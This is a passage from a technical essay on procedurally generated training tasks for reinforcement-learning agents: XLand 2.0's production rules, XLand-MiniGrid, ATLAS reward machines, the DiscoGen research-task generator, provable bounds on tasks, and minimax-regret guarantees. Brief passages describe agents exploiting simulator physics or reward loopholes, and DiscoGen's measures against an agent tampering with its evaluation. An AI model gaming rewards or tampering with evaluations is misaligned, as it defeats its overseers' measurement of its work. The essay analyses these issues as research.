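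*Reward Machines* (2020) shows that a machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. Every goal in XLand is therefore a one-state reward machine, and XLand can't express the two-cube task, which needs a second state. A reward machine can count to three by using a separate state for each visit, but its number of states is fixed, so it can't keep a count that may grow without limit. A designer who replaced XLand's goals with reward machines would still have to choose the predicates and the maximum number of states. In the second version of XLand, used in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, each task instead includes rules that transform objects.

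## Generators whose parameters include rules, event sequences and code modules

XLand varies the goal but not the rules of its world, and none of its goals can reward events for happening in a particular order. Later generators removed such limits by making fixed features into parameters, as Enhanced POET had done with the shape of the ground. XLand 2.0 varies the rules by which objects change, and a more recent UED method varies the sequence of events that an instruction asks for. A 2026 generator of machine-learning research tasks varies which parts of a program the agent may rewrite. In all of them, people still chose the vocabulary from which the generator builds its tasks.

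### Rules that transform objects

DeepMind used XLand 2.0 to train an agent called AdA, which has to work out how each new world behaves. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* defines a production rule as a condition and a list of objects, which may be empty. When the condition becomes true, the simulator removes the objects mentioned in the condition and adds the ones on the list. A rule could be:

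near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube

When a yellow sphere comes within a metre of a black cube, the sphere disappears and a purple cube appears. The black cube is also on the list of resulting objects, so the world still has one afterwards.

With such rules, the order of events can matter even though the reward still depends only on the current state. For example, a designer can express the earlier task of holding a black cube and then a purple cube by making "hold a purple cube" the goal, starting the world without a purple cube, and adding the rule "hold(player, black cube) → purple cube". The player then has to pick up the black cube first. The presence of the purple cube records that this has happened, so the task doesn't need the separate memory that a reward machine would use.

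Rules can also make mistakes permanent. The original XLand's training worlds had no traps, but XLand 2.0's sampler adds dead-end rules, which can use up an object the player needs and produce only useless ones.

In a hand-built test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, which doesn't exist at the start. The task has two hidden rules, one that creates the cube and one that destroys the objects needed to make it. The simulator resets the world between trials, but the agent, AdA, keeps its memory, so it can still learn from a ruined first trial. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and either got the cube or could no longer make it. With eight, its score in the last trial was close to that of a version trained further on the test tasks.

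A task can hide rules in three ways. It can hide a whole rule, so the player knows only that the rule exists. It can hide one object wherever it appears in the rules. It can also hide the relation in a condition while still showing the objects.

The vocabulary is small, with 12 kinds of object (four shapes in three colours) and four relations (touching, near, hold and see). Conditions and goals use these relations and their negations. AdA's input has room for 16 rules, each with up to three conditions and four new objects, although every task in the experiments used one condition per rule. The training sampler builds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence. It starts the world with the objects that the first rule needs and up to ten distractors, then adds the dead ends. One hand-built test task needs a chain of seven rules, so the encoding allows longer chains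 than the sampler produces.

XLand 2.0 also dropped some of the original grammar. Goals can no longer join conditions with "and" or "or", and they can't mention floors. Rules make up for some of this. For example, two rules that produce the same object give the player two ways to reach a goal. In the multiplayer version, immovable objects can mark a place the player has to go to, as a coloured floor used to.

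### From 10⁴⁰ tasks to a fixed pool

The published estimate is at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, assuming at most five rules, three new objects per rule and 20 objects in the scene. A rough count gives a similar figure. The estimate uses seven predicates, so there are 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 conditions, and there are 455 possible lists of up to three objects. Together these make 458,640 rules and about 1.7 × 10²⁶ sets of five. Multiplying by 1,008 goals and 2.3 × 10⁸ starting collections of objects gives about 4 × 10³⁷ tasks. The seven options for hiding information raise the total to 3 × 10³⁸ if they apply to the task as a whole, or 6 × 10⁴¹ if they apply to each rule separately.

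AdA could train on only a tiny part of this space. The researchers sampled a pool of tasks in advance, which they describe as a convenience, and the curriculum chose from that pool. The larger of the two pools combined 500,000 games with 50,000 worlds, for 25 billion tasks. A game outside the pool could never come up in training, even if the grammar allowed it.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing tasks. The first, no-op filtering, runs AdA ten times on a proposed task and does the same with a policy that takes no action. With the published thresholds, a task has to pass these tests:

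1. AdA earns at least 40% of the trial's length in reward in no more than five attempts, so it hasn't mastered the task.
2. AdA beats the inactive policy's best score at least once, or falls below its worst score at least three times, by a margin of 1% of the trial's length.
3. AdA's best and worst scores differ by at least that margin.

Unlike the original XLand filter, the second test can admit tasks in which acting reduces the player's reward, such as one where the player already has the reward and loses it by touching something. The new filter has another test to exclude tasks where doing nothing scores too well, but its threshold is 110% of the trial's length. If a satisfied goal gives a reward of 1 per step, the score can't exceed 100% of that length, so every task passes this test.

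The other method is a version of robust PLR. It keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks and scores each one by the size of AdA's prediction errors in the last trial, because errors in earlier trials may only mean that AdA was exploring. Both methods did much better than uniform sampling from the pool, and PLR did better than the filter when AdA had many trials.

Agents trained on the larger pool of 25 billion tasks also scored higher than agents trained on 200 million, particularly at the 20th percentile of test tasks. Variety within the pool probably matters too. With varied worlds, enlarging the network helped up to at least 75 million parameters in its main component, but when every world was the same empty room, it stopped helping beyond 42 million. However, the two groups of agents began by imitating different pretrained agents, so the worlds may not explain the whole difference.

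AdA still failed at some tasks that the rules can express. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. People could solve this task, but AdA couldn't, even after a human demonstration. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, situations where one object has to move another are extremely rare in XLand, and the demonstrations could not overcome the limitations of the training distribution. Fixing this would probably require the sampler to produce such tasks more often, rather than more rules in the grammar.

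### Fourteen goals and eleven rules on a grid

DeepMind did not release XLand. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open version on a two-dimensional grid, which a program can simulate at millions of steps per second. In the table, a and b are the objects a rule needs, and c is the object it produces.

| Condition | As a goal | As a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent holds a | Yes | a becomes c |
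| Agent is next to a | Yes | a becomes c |
| a is directly above, below, left or right of the agent (four versions) | Yes | a becomes c |
| a is next to b | Yes | a and b become c |
| b is directly above, below, left or right of a (four versions) | Yes | a and b become c |
| Agent is on tile a | Yes | No |
| Agent is at a given position | Yes | No |
| a is at a given position | Yes | No |

There are 14 goals and 11 rules, not counting an empty placeholder in each list. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns them into a red circle, and the goal is to get the red circle next to a green circle. If the agent puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer reach the goal in that trial.

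The generator builds each task as a tree, with the goal at the top, the rules that make the goal's objects below it, and the rules that make those rules' input objects below them. Each object can serve as an input only once in the tree. Ten colours and seven shapes give 70 possible objects. If every goal and rule takes two objects, five levels (counting the goal as one) need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 objects, and a sixth would bring the total to 126. Full trees can therefore have at most five levels, which matches the maximum depth Nikulin and colleagues report. The number of colours and shapes thus sets an implicit task bound on how many stages a task can have. Trees with fewer branches use fewer objects and can go deeper.

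The benchmarks stay within this limit.

| Benchmark | Levels of rules below the goal | Most rules, including distractors | Available sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 1 million tasks |
| Small | 1 | 4 | 1 million |
| Medium | 2 | 9 | 1 million or 3 million |
| High | 3 | 18 | 1 million or 3 million |

Users can generate new sets of tasks with other settings, but they have to change the source code to add a new kind of rule, because the compiled program needs a fixed list of rules. The developers hope the existing rules will cover most common uses. They treat this restriction mainly as a technical convenience, but they list other gaps as limitations, including the lack of other players, varied mazes, combined goals and rules that produce more than one object.

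Nikulin and colleagues also trained agents only on tasks where the agent had to hold an object, stand next to one or put two objects side by side, then tested them on the other kinds of goal. The agents did much worse on the new goals, even in the trivial benchmark, which has no rules. Some of the new goals are stricter because they require an object to be on a particular side, so without a comparison agent trained on the new goals, it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity.

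### Instructions that specify an order of events

XLand 2.0 keeps track of progress by changing objects. The method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, called ATLAS, puts the memory in the task instead, by writing each instruction as a reward machine:

⟨U, P, δ, R, u₀, u_A⟩

U is a finite set of states, and P is a set of propositions that the program can check against the agent's observations. The function δ gives the machine's next state, and R gives the reward for moving between two states. The machine starts in u₀ and finishes in the accepting state u_A.

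The machine for the instruction "go to a ball, then go to a red square" needs three states. It moves from u₀ to u₁ when the agent is in front of a ball, and from u₁ to u_A when the agent is in front of a red square. Only the second move gives a reward of 1. The agent's network receives an encoding of the whole machine and its current state, so the agent can plan beyond the next event.

The propositions describe balls, squares, keys and doors. An instruction can name one of six colours or leave the colour open, which gives 21 descriptions of movable objects. Doors can also be open, closed, locked or unspecified, which gives 28 descriptions. The vocabulary consists of:

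- 49 propositions about what is in front of the agent
- 21 about what it is carrying
- 231 about two movable objects being next to each other
- 588 about a movable object being next to a door

The vocabulary has 889 propositions, over 40 times as many as the largest vocabulary in the earlier work that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compare. The default sampler draws a sequence of one to five propositions, so a machine has at most six states. There are about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ possible instructions, before counting the levels they can be combined with, which have one, two, four or six rooms and up to 20 objects.

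These instructions can't forbid an event or offer alternatives, because a default machine has a single path and ignores every event except the next step. They also can't refer to "the ball on your left". The six-state cap is a training setting. The paper leaves programs, other formal languages and machines that call one another for future work. A more expressive task space did not automatically produce better agents. In a separate experiment, agents trained on tasks with branching paths solved about 35% fewer of the hand-built test problems than agents trained on single paths.

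ATLAS can change both the level and the task in a task-level pair. Level edits add rooms or move objects, for example, and task edits replace a proposition or add or remove a state. If an attempt ends partway through an instruction, ATLAS can also turn the completed part into an easier task, or the rest into a new task that starts where the agent stopped. Each mutation makes 7 to 10 edits. Unlike ACCEL's published maze edits, these edits stay within the sampler's limits, so they can't add a seventh state or exceed the maximum number of objects for the number of rooms.

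When the sampler draws instructions and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs are solvable. In most pairs, the instruction requires something that the level doesn't contain or the agent can't reach. Agents trained on these pairs with domain randomization solved almost nothing. Those trained with Robust PLR or ACCEL did far better, because these methods gave higher scores to pairs that the agent could sometimes solve. The share of solvable pairs in the methods' stores eventually approached 100%.

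Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then restricted each instruction to objects present in its level. The share of solvable pairs rose to 83.4%, and domain randomization caught up with the other methods, at about 92% on the hand-built problems. Robust PLR and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3%. Most of the benefit of choosing pairs by regret therefore seems to have come from filtering out unsolvable pairs, and a simple rule in the sampler did this nearly as well. The rule excludes few useful tasks, if any, because an agent can't complete an instruction about an object that isn't in the level.

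Changing tasks and levels together still helped ACCEL. Its agents did significantly worse when the researchers turned off either the level edits or the task edits. Performance also fell by about 40% when ACCEL made only one edit at a time, and by about 15% when it made three. A single edit to either the instruction or the level may often break the match between them, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

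### Research tasks built from code modules

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to research. Its generator, DiscoGen, creates tasks in which a language-model agent writes or improves part of a machine-learning program. The configuration file has seven settings, shown here with the values from one example.

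| Choice | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Field of machine learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Modules the agent may edit | Loss function and neural network |
| Datasets for developing the algorithm | Ant and Freeway (two simulated environments) |
| Hidden datasets for the final test | Pusher and Craftax |
| Backend | A network with memory |
| What counts as success | Best final score (or least energy or time) |
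| Starting code | Empty functions (or working ones) |

For a field with m modules, d datasets and b backends, the number of tasks is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 2 is the number of kinds of starting code, and the 3 is the number of measures of success. At least one of the m modules has to be editable, which leaves 2ᵐ − 1 possible sets of editable modules. Each of the d datasets is used for development, the final test or neither, which gives 3ᵈ arrangements. The rest of the formula removes arrangements that leave development or the final test without any data.

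DiscoGen's 14 fields have 99,299,115,384 tasks. (The published table lists three backends for trajectory prediction but a task count that fits only one. Correcting the count would add 2,160 tasks.) About 98% of the tasks come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, because it has 17 datasets. The fields have 60 modules in total, which allow only 464 choices of what the agent should write. The remaining variation comes from the data, the backend, the measure of success and the starting code. The choice of data matters, since Goldie and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms often changed from one dataset to another.

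Practice on more tasks seems to help. A language model revised an agent's instructions 30 times, using either the same task throughout or a new one each time. In fields not used for the revisions, the agent's success rate was 65.0% with one task and 72.3% with 30. Its rating on the hidden datasets also rose from 983 to 1,024, although the confidence intervals overlap.

In the example task, the optimizer and the training loop are fixed, though another configuration could make them editable. The code that creates the simulated environments isn't one of the modules, so no configuration can make it editable. The agent can change fixed files while it works, but DiscoGen overwrites them before the final test so that the agent can't tamper with the evaluation. DiscoGen also creates the code for the final test only after the agent has finished, which keeps the identity of the hidden datasets secret.

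These measures limit the agent's behaviour less than they limit the task. An editable module can contain any code, including imports of other packages, and the final test runs that code. For security, the agent works in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer.

Goldie and colleagues present the limit partly as a safeguard. They argue that the tasks are well defined and come from codebases that people selected, and they don't believe the generator could propose an unsafe task from the current 14 fields. This is a judgement about the fields, which are few enough for someone to check. It doesn't cover how people might use the algorithms, and Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that others could use them on harmful data.

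The same paper treats the short list of fields as a limitation and invites outside contributions. A new dataset roughly triples the number of tasks in its field, and a new module roughly doubles it. A new field may add far fewer tasks but introduce an entirely different kind of research, so the number of tasks a contribution adds is a poor guide to how carefully someone should review it.

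## What a designer can prove about every generated task

DiscoGen's designers could vouch for its tasks partly because a person can look through 14 fields of research. A space of 6 × 10⁴⁷ mazes is too large to inspect that way, but a designer can still establish some facts about all of them by reasoning about the parameters and the decoder. Such a fact is a structural guarantee, meaning a statement that is true of every task in the task space and that someone can prove without running the teacher.

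### Proving a property for every setting

Write D for the decoder, ξ for the random seed and P for the property in question. The designer has to show that

P(D(θ, ξ)) holds for every θ in Θ and every ξ

The proof holds whatever the teacher learns, because the teacher can only pick a θ and the proof covers every θ it could pick.

On the toy grid, the designer can prove from the code that no level has more than two walls, because the decoder runs its wall-placing step twice and each run adds at most one wall. Solving all 232 levels is an easier way to show that no solvable level takes more than six moves. Full-size generators have far too many levels to solve one by one, so the designer has to reason from the code.

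Random testing is a poor substitute for proof. If a designer draws a million mazes uniformly from PAIRED's task space and none of them breaks a given rule, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about three mazes in a million break it. But the space contains 6 × 10⁴⁷ mazes, so about 10⁴² of them could still break the rule, and a teacher that searches for unusual mazes may well find some.

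For methods that edit levels, the designer also has to show that the starting levels have the property and that no edit can destroy it, so every later level has it too. If this argument depends on which edits the teacher can make, it covers only the levels those edits can produce from the starting levels, and anyone who adds a new kind of edit has to redo it.

### Two bounds on the return

In the original XLand, the undiscounted return on every task lies between 0 and 900. The proof has four steps:

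1. In any state, each predicate is either true (1) or false (0), and so is its negation.
2. A goal combines predicates using only minimum and maximum. The minimum or maximum of a set of zeros and ones is itself 0 or 1, so every goal pays 0 or 1 at each time step.
3. Every episode stops after 900 steps.
4. The return is therefore the number of steps on which the state satisfies the player's goal, a whole number from 0 to 900.

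The proof doesn't depend on the world, the co-players' goals or their policies, so it also covers co-players that nobody has trained yet. Nobody can prove a lower limit for the whole grammar. Stooke and colleagues give the example of a goal to see a purple sphere or not see one, which is true in every state, so any policy earns 900.

The limit of 900 is useful for measuring agents because no agent can score above it. Stooke and colleagues report that their final agent averaged 585 on a set of hand-built tasks, and call this provably at least 65% of the optimal value. They don't show the calculation, but 585 / 900 = 0.65, so they presumably used this limit. For their larger test set, they instead compared each score with an estimate of the best achievable result, computed from trained agents. The final agent's median score was 112% of the estimate, since such estimates can be too low.

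In ACCEL's maze, the return lies between 0 and 1. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, a student that reaches the goal after T steps receives 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is 250, and a student that fails receives 0. T is between 1 and 250, so a successful student receives between 0 and 0.996. The expected return is an average of these values, so it stays in the same range, and so does regret. The proof doesn't depend on the walls, so it still holds when edits take a maze past the random generator's limit of 60 blocks.

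Similar environments can have different reward ranges. ACCEL's lava grid subtracts 0.01 from the student's reward for every step, so a student that has taken 50 steps without finding the goal has a total reward of −0.5. The mazes in ACCEL and PAIRED also differ slightly. In ACCEL's maze, a student that reaches the goal on the last step gets 0, the same as one that never reaches it, while any success in PAIRED's maze gets at least 0.1.

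A student's training signal can also differ from its return. When PAIRED's two students trained on regret, Dennis and colleagues subtracted a penalty at every step, equal to the other student's best return divided by the maximum number of steps. If the antagonist's best return is 0.964, a protagonist that spends all 250 steps without finding the goal has a return of 0, but its training signal adds up to −0.964.

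The walker's reward allows a different kind of proof. Unless the robot falls, Wang and colleagues pay it at each step

130 × Δx − 5 × Δ(hull angle) − 0.00035 × torque

where Δx is the distance it moves forward. Over an episode, the Δx terms add up to the net distance travelled. A walker therefore can't earn extra points by rocking back and forth, on any terrain that POET or ACCEL could generate. Forward movement contributes at most 130 times the length of the course.

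### What each system secures, and how

The table below compares four systems. "Construction" means a designer can prove the property from the parameter space and the simulator. "Filter" means a program tests each level and rejects those that fail. "Objective" means the teacher's objective favours levels with the property, but the teacher can still propose others. "Absent" means nothing ensures the property.

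| Property | PAIRED's maze | ACCEL's walker | POET | XLand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible kinds of object | Construction | Construction | Construction | Construction |
| Dynamics | Construction | Construction | Construction | Construction for the physics, absent for co-players |
| What earns reward | Construction | Construction | Construction | Construction |
| Episode length | Construction (at most 250 steps) | Construction (presumably POET's limit) | Construction (at most 2,000 steps) | Construction (exactly 900 steps) |
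| Solvability | Objective | Objective | Filter, for partial progress only | Filter, for earning some reward |

Stooke and colleagues point out that, from one player's perspective, the other players' actions are part of XLand's dynamics. A student could therefore face the same world and goal in two generations but find that the world responds differently because the co-players had become stronger.

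The row on objects covers their kinds and not their sizes, which POET caps on every mutation and ACCEL may not.

A designer can prove most of the entries in the table because they involve parts of the simulator that no setting can change, or that a setting can change only by choosing from a short list of options. Solvability is harder to prove because it depends on how all the parts of a level fit together and, for the walker, on what its body can do.

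### Solvability

A program could easily check whether a maze in PAIRED is solvable. The student can be in any of 169 cells and face any of four directions, so a standard search has only 676 combinations to cover. It finds the fewest steps to the goal or establishes that there is no route. If the decoder ran this search and discarded mazes with no route, the table's entry would change from "objective" to "filter". Dennis and colleagues wanted a method that also works when a developer has no such test, so they advise only that the encoding should let a random adversary produce feasible environments.

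Nobody has a comparable test for the walker, because it would have to establish what the best possible policy can do. ACCEL's paper describes its regret objective as a way "to ensure levels are solvable", but that is too strong, because the score measures how far the student exceeds its own predictions. If a student predicts 20 points and earns 60 before stopping at a gap that no walker could cross, the terrain gets a positive score even though it is impossible to complete.

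POET's filter has a similar weakness, because an agent can earn the required 50 points without crossing the terrain. But often a walker later reaches the far end. One such walker is enough to prove that the course is solvable, because POET stores the random seed with each terrain and can reproduce the course exactly. The proof covers only that seed, since the same parameters with another seed could produce a combination of obstacles that no walker can cross.

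XLand's filter establishes more at the start, because the student has to beat a random control policy. Returns in XLand are never negative, so if the required margin isn't negative either, the student must have earned some reward at least once. This shows that the goal is achievable in that world with those co-players. One rewarded step is enough to show this, so the goal may be achievable only briefly.

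Designers can also make every level solvable by construction, but this may exclude useful levels. On the toy grid, a single wall can't cut off any open cell, so a cap of one wall makes every level solvable, but it also removes all the six-move levels. XLand's tile rules exclude fewer useful levels, but they only keep the playable area connected and don't ensure that a player can achieve its goal there.

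### Permitted tasks and permitted behaviour

A proof about what earns reward doesn't limit how the student gets it. In XLand's hide and seek, no goal mentions the tagging gadget, but a hider that has one can use it to remove the seeker for three seconds. An episode's 900 steps correspond to two minutes, so each tag should give the hider about 22 steps of reward, plus however long the seeker needs to find the hider again.

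Stooke and colleagues saw their agents use the gadget in a similarly general way. The agents tagged players who were holding an object relevant to the agents' own goals, whatever those players intended to do with it. This habit was useful across many games, though no goal specified it.

According to Wang and colleagues, the walker's reward also puts "almost no constraints on agents' behaviors" beyond encouraging an upright hull and low torque. One agent was trained from scratch on a course with wide gaps, an ordinary task for the generator. It slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and stood there until time ran out, which broke no rule.

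To exclude a behaviour, a designer has to show that no policy can produce it on any level. The bounds on the return also hold for every policy. To exclude tagging, the designer would have to change the worlds. XLand's other gadget, the freeze gadget, works only on objects, so if every player had that one, no player could use a gadget to remove another, whatever it learned. This is easy to prove because tagging depends on a single piece of equipment.

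Most behaviours that people worry about are harder to isolate. Players in XLand can obstruct each other by standing in a doorway, carrying off an object or blocking a ramp, but they need the same movements for almost every legitimate task. A designer who removed those movements to prevent obstruction would also remove most of XLand's tasks.

### Errors in the code and routes around it

The proofs also depend on the code doing what the designer thinks it does. In ACCEL's maze, a bug that allowed one extra step would give a success on that step a reward of 1 − 251/250 = −0.004, just outside the proved range. A published description is weaker evidence than the code. XLand's researchers, for example, can't have used their goal-sampling procedure exactly as printed.

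Physics engines cause more trouble, because learning algorithms are good at finding their faults. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, hiders learned to exploit the simulated contact physics to remove ramps from the play area so that seekers couldn't use them. A designer looking at the layout might have concluded that the walls would keep every object inside. XLand also encloses its playable area with four walls, so a similar conclusion about XLand would depend on its physics engine.

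The limit of 900 is more robust. It would still hold if a bug let objects pass through walls, because its proof uses only the reward formula and the step counter. When designers can choose which properties to rely on, they should probably prefer those whose proofs use as little of the simulator as possible.

Levels can also reach the student without passing through the code that the designer checked. If an editor can add blocks without checking the random generator's block limit, as in ACCEL's mazes, edited levels can exceed that limit. A program that loads hand-built levels from a file might skip the decoder. The designer needs to list every way a level can enter training and either prove the property for each one or test every level just before the student plays it. Such a test would be a filter, but it would be reliable for a property as simple as the number of blocks.

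### How often an allowed task comes up

Two teachers that share a parameter space share all its structural guarantees, but they can still give students very different training. For example, a designer can prove that no solvable level on the toy grid takes more than six moves without knowing whether the student will ever practise a six-move level.

XLand's training tasks changed a good deal without any change to the grammar. Co-players became stronger and games more competitive, and Stooke and colleagues found that more predicates had to change from their starting state before players earned any reward.

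To guarantee a minimum frequency, the designer has to restrict the teacher as well. Suppose half of all training levels on the toy grid come from random sampling, and the teacher chooses the rest. Random sampling produces a six-move level about once in 162 draws, so six-move levels make up at least one in 324 training levels on average, whatever the teacher chooses. The teacher could still fill its entire half with a single level, so a designer who wants to keep a student from seeing the same level too often would need a separate cap on repeats.

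### Obstacle or safeguard

Researchers who work on open-endedness mostly want to remove these bounds. Wang and colleagues argue in the POET paper that in a truly open-ended system, the environment must change, and ultimately the reward function too. They write that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. Stooke and colleagues describe their training process as potentially open-ended, limited only by the agent's network and by what the environment space can express. From this point of view, requiring every task to share a property prevents the system from ever developing in ways that depend on tasks without it.

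On safety, Hughes and colleagues observe that current open-ended systems, including XLand, operate in narrow simulated environments. They expect the dangers to become more pressing as simulations broaden or systems continue to learn in the real world. This implies that narrowness has offered some protection, but they don't recommend keeping it. Instead, they suggest remedies that apply to the agent, namely safer exploration and penalties for large impacts on the environment.

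In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. Clune and Lehman had also worked on POET. One reason they give for doubt is that small changes to the starting conditions can have unpredictable effects, as in other complex systems. They also think there may be higher-level regularities that designers could exploit, but they make few confident recommendations.

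They propose studying how changes to a system's incentives or encoding affect what it discovers, which comes close to the subject of structural guarantees. They also propose studying how to find good points in a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, which they call selective discovery. Their simple benchmark for this is to find as many new policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

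A bounded parameter space solves this problem for levels, since the teacher can't evaluate a level it can't express, but it doesn't solve the benchmark, which is about policies. In a maze with walls, some policies will make the agent walk into them, and limiting where the walls stand won't prevent that. Ecoffet and colleagues also expect many near-term risks to come from unexpected failures when agents move from simulation to the real world. A proof about simulated tasks can't rule out those failures because it doesn't cover the real world.

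The most recent of these safety papers has a wider scope. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are mainly concerned with open-ended agents built on large language models. They argue that a constraint which works early on may stop working as the agent and its environment evolve. They put the problem formally. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would cause, and let M_t be what an observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

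R_t(A) = E[ h(A) | M_t ]

An artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails over time if one artifact stays within the threshold but a later one exceeds it.

A structural guarantee would prevent this kind of failure. If h(A) ≤ ε for every artifact the system can produce, the expected harm is at most ε however much the teacher has learned. The limit of 900 in XLand holds for the fifth generation of agents as well as the first. By contrast, the terrains that POET's score filter accepts change as the agents improve.

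It is hard to find a harm that depends only on the level. A maze or an obstacle course hardly harms anyone by itself. In most settings the trained agent is the artifact that matters, and the parameter space doesn't limit what that agent might do outside the generated levels. The argument applies more directly to generators whose tasks could be dangerous in themselves, such as research problems.

Sheth and colleagues propose several kinds of constraint. A system could explore only within a set distance of behaviours known to be safe. It could have a complexity budget, which limits how much each new artifact may differ from the last. Or it could follow fixed rules, which they expect to prevent some classes of failure but not all. They add that designers may be able to specify constraints formally in simpler domains. POET already has something like a complexity budget, because each mutation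 can raise the maximum stump height by only 0.2.

They also describe a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They support this with one example, the fast-growing agent platform OpenClaw, where an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry of add-on skills. "Necessarily" seems too strong for bounded generators, because some restrictions, such as ATLAS's rule that instructions mention only objects in the level, remove almost only impossible tasks. The trade-off does apply to restrictions that also remove hard but solvable levels, such as the one-wall cap on the toy grid.

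Sheth and colleagues accept weaker safety guarantees for open-ended research in low-stakes areas such as art and games. They want tighter constraints where failures could be severe or irreversible, rather than broad limits on the research. By that standard, the mazes, walkers and XLand games did not need a proof of safety.

### The reasons that designers gave

The designers of the five systems give practical reasons for many of their limits. Dennis and colleagues kept PAIRED's cap on walls because it led to better training. The ACCEL paper justifies its range of 0 to 60 blocks as enough for PLR, which has no task space of its own, to form a curriculum. Wang and colleagues say only that POET's encoding is simple. Stooke and colleagues limited XLand's set of building blocks partly to keep tasks consistent, which they thought would help agents develop general behaviour.

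Safety isn't among these reasons, so it would be a mistake to describe POET's limit on stump height, for example, as a safety measure that Enhanced POET removed. The closest thing to a safety claim comes from DiscoGen, which isn't one of the five systems.

Dennis and colleagues make a safety argument that favours larger task spaces. They write that many risks come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer hadn't considered, and they hope that generated environments will reveal such cases before deployment. A generator can reveal only cases that it can produce. PAIRED's designers can prove that no maze contains a door, but this also means that training can't reveal what a student would do when it meets one.

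## What regret-based training guarantees about the student

A structural guarantee covers only the tasks, but regret-based training adds one about how the student performs in them. If training reaches an equilibrium, the student's worst regret over all levels in Θ is as low as any policy can make it. This guarantee doesn't extend to levels outside Θ, and even within Θ it depends on conditions that real training only partly meets.

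### PAIRED's theorems

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a rule for choosing a policy without knowing which level will come up. For each policy, find the level where its regret is highest, then choose the policy whose highest regret is lowest:

min over π of [ max over θ in Θ of Regret(θ, π) ]

Dennis and colleagues prove that this rule chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under certain conditions. Suppose every attempt counts as either a success or a failure, and let G be the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure. The theorem assumes that:

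- the returns for successes differ from one another by less than G
- the returns for failures also differ by less than G
- a single policy exists that succeeds on every solvable level

That policy's regret is always below G. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least G there, so the rule never chooses it.

Rules other than minimax regret can select policies that fail on some levels. In one example there are five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as a success. A cautious policy earns 75 on every level. Five risky policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and each fails on a different level. The risky policies average 80, so training for the best average return favours one of them. But their worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the cautious policy, so minimax regret selects the cautious one.

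PAIRED's mazes don't meet the first condition. A successful student earns between 0.1 and 0.996 and a failed one earns 0, so the returns for success can differ by almost 0.9, while G is 0.1. Suppose one policy solves a ten-step maze perfectly but fails a hundred-step maze, where the best return is 0.64. Another solves the hundred-step maze perfectly but takes 200 steps to finish the ten-step maze, earning 0.28 instead of 0.964. The first policy's worst regret is 0.64 and the second's is 0.684, so minimax regret selects the first policy, even though it fails a maze and the second solves both. A flat reward of 1 for reaching the goal would meet the condition.

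The third condition may fail too. The student sees only a five-by-five area, and perhaps no policy can find the goal in every solvable maze within 250 steps. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* describes a minimax regret student as able to solve all solvable environments, but that claim is too strong without these conditions.

Dennis and colleagues' second theorem gives two conditions under which PAIRED produces a minimax regret policy. First, the three networks must be at a Nash equilibrium, where none can increase its own reward by changing its behaviour alone. Second, the adversary and the antagonist must be unable to increase their shared reward by changing their behaviour together. The proof treats these two as one player. The protagonist loses whatever that player gains, so the game is zero-sum and the standard minimax theorem applies.

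The condition about changing together excludes some useless equilibria. Suppose the adversary always builds an impossible maze and both students stand still. No network can gain by changing alone, because earning any reward takes both a solvable maze and a student that moves. But the adversary and the antagonist could gain together if the adversary built an easy maze and the antagonist learned to solve it. Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is also true when both always earn nothing.

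### Replay and editing

Prioritized level replay has no antagonist, so Jiang and colleagues use a different game. With probability p the student trains on a level from a teacher that maximizes regret, and otherwise it trains on a random level. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the student's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

2 · (B⁺ − B⁻) · (1 − p)

In a maze with returns between 0 and 1, p = 0.5 gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. With p = 0.95, the bound is 0.1. Robust PLR trains the student only on replayed levels, which amounts to setting p to 1, so the excess disappears and the student follows a minimax regret policy at equilibrium. ACCEL also trains only on replayed levels, and its paper states the same result.

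These proofs assume the teacher can choose any level in Θ. The real program chooses only from the levels it has stored, so in practice the guarantee covers at most the reachable set. Editing can extend that set beyond what the random generator produces. If ACCEL's edits take mazes past the generator's limit of 60 blocks, those mazes count towards the worst case too.

### Adding one level can change the best policy

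Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, with these returns on three levels:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Worst regret on levels 1 and 2 | Worst regret on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

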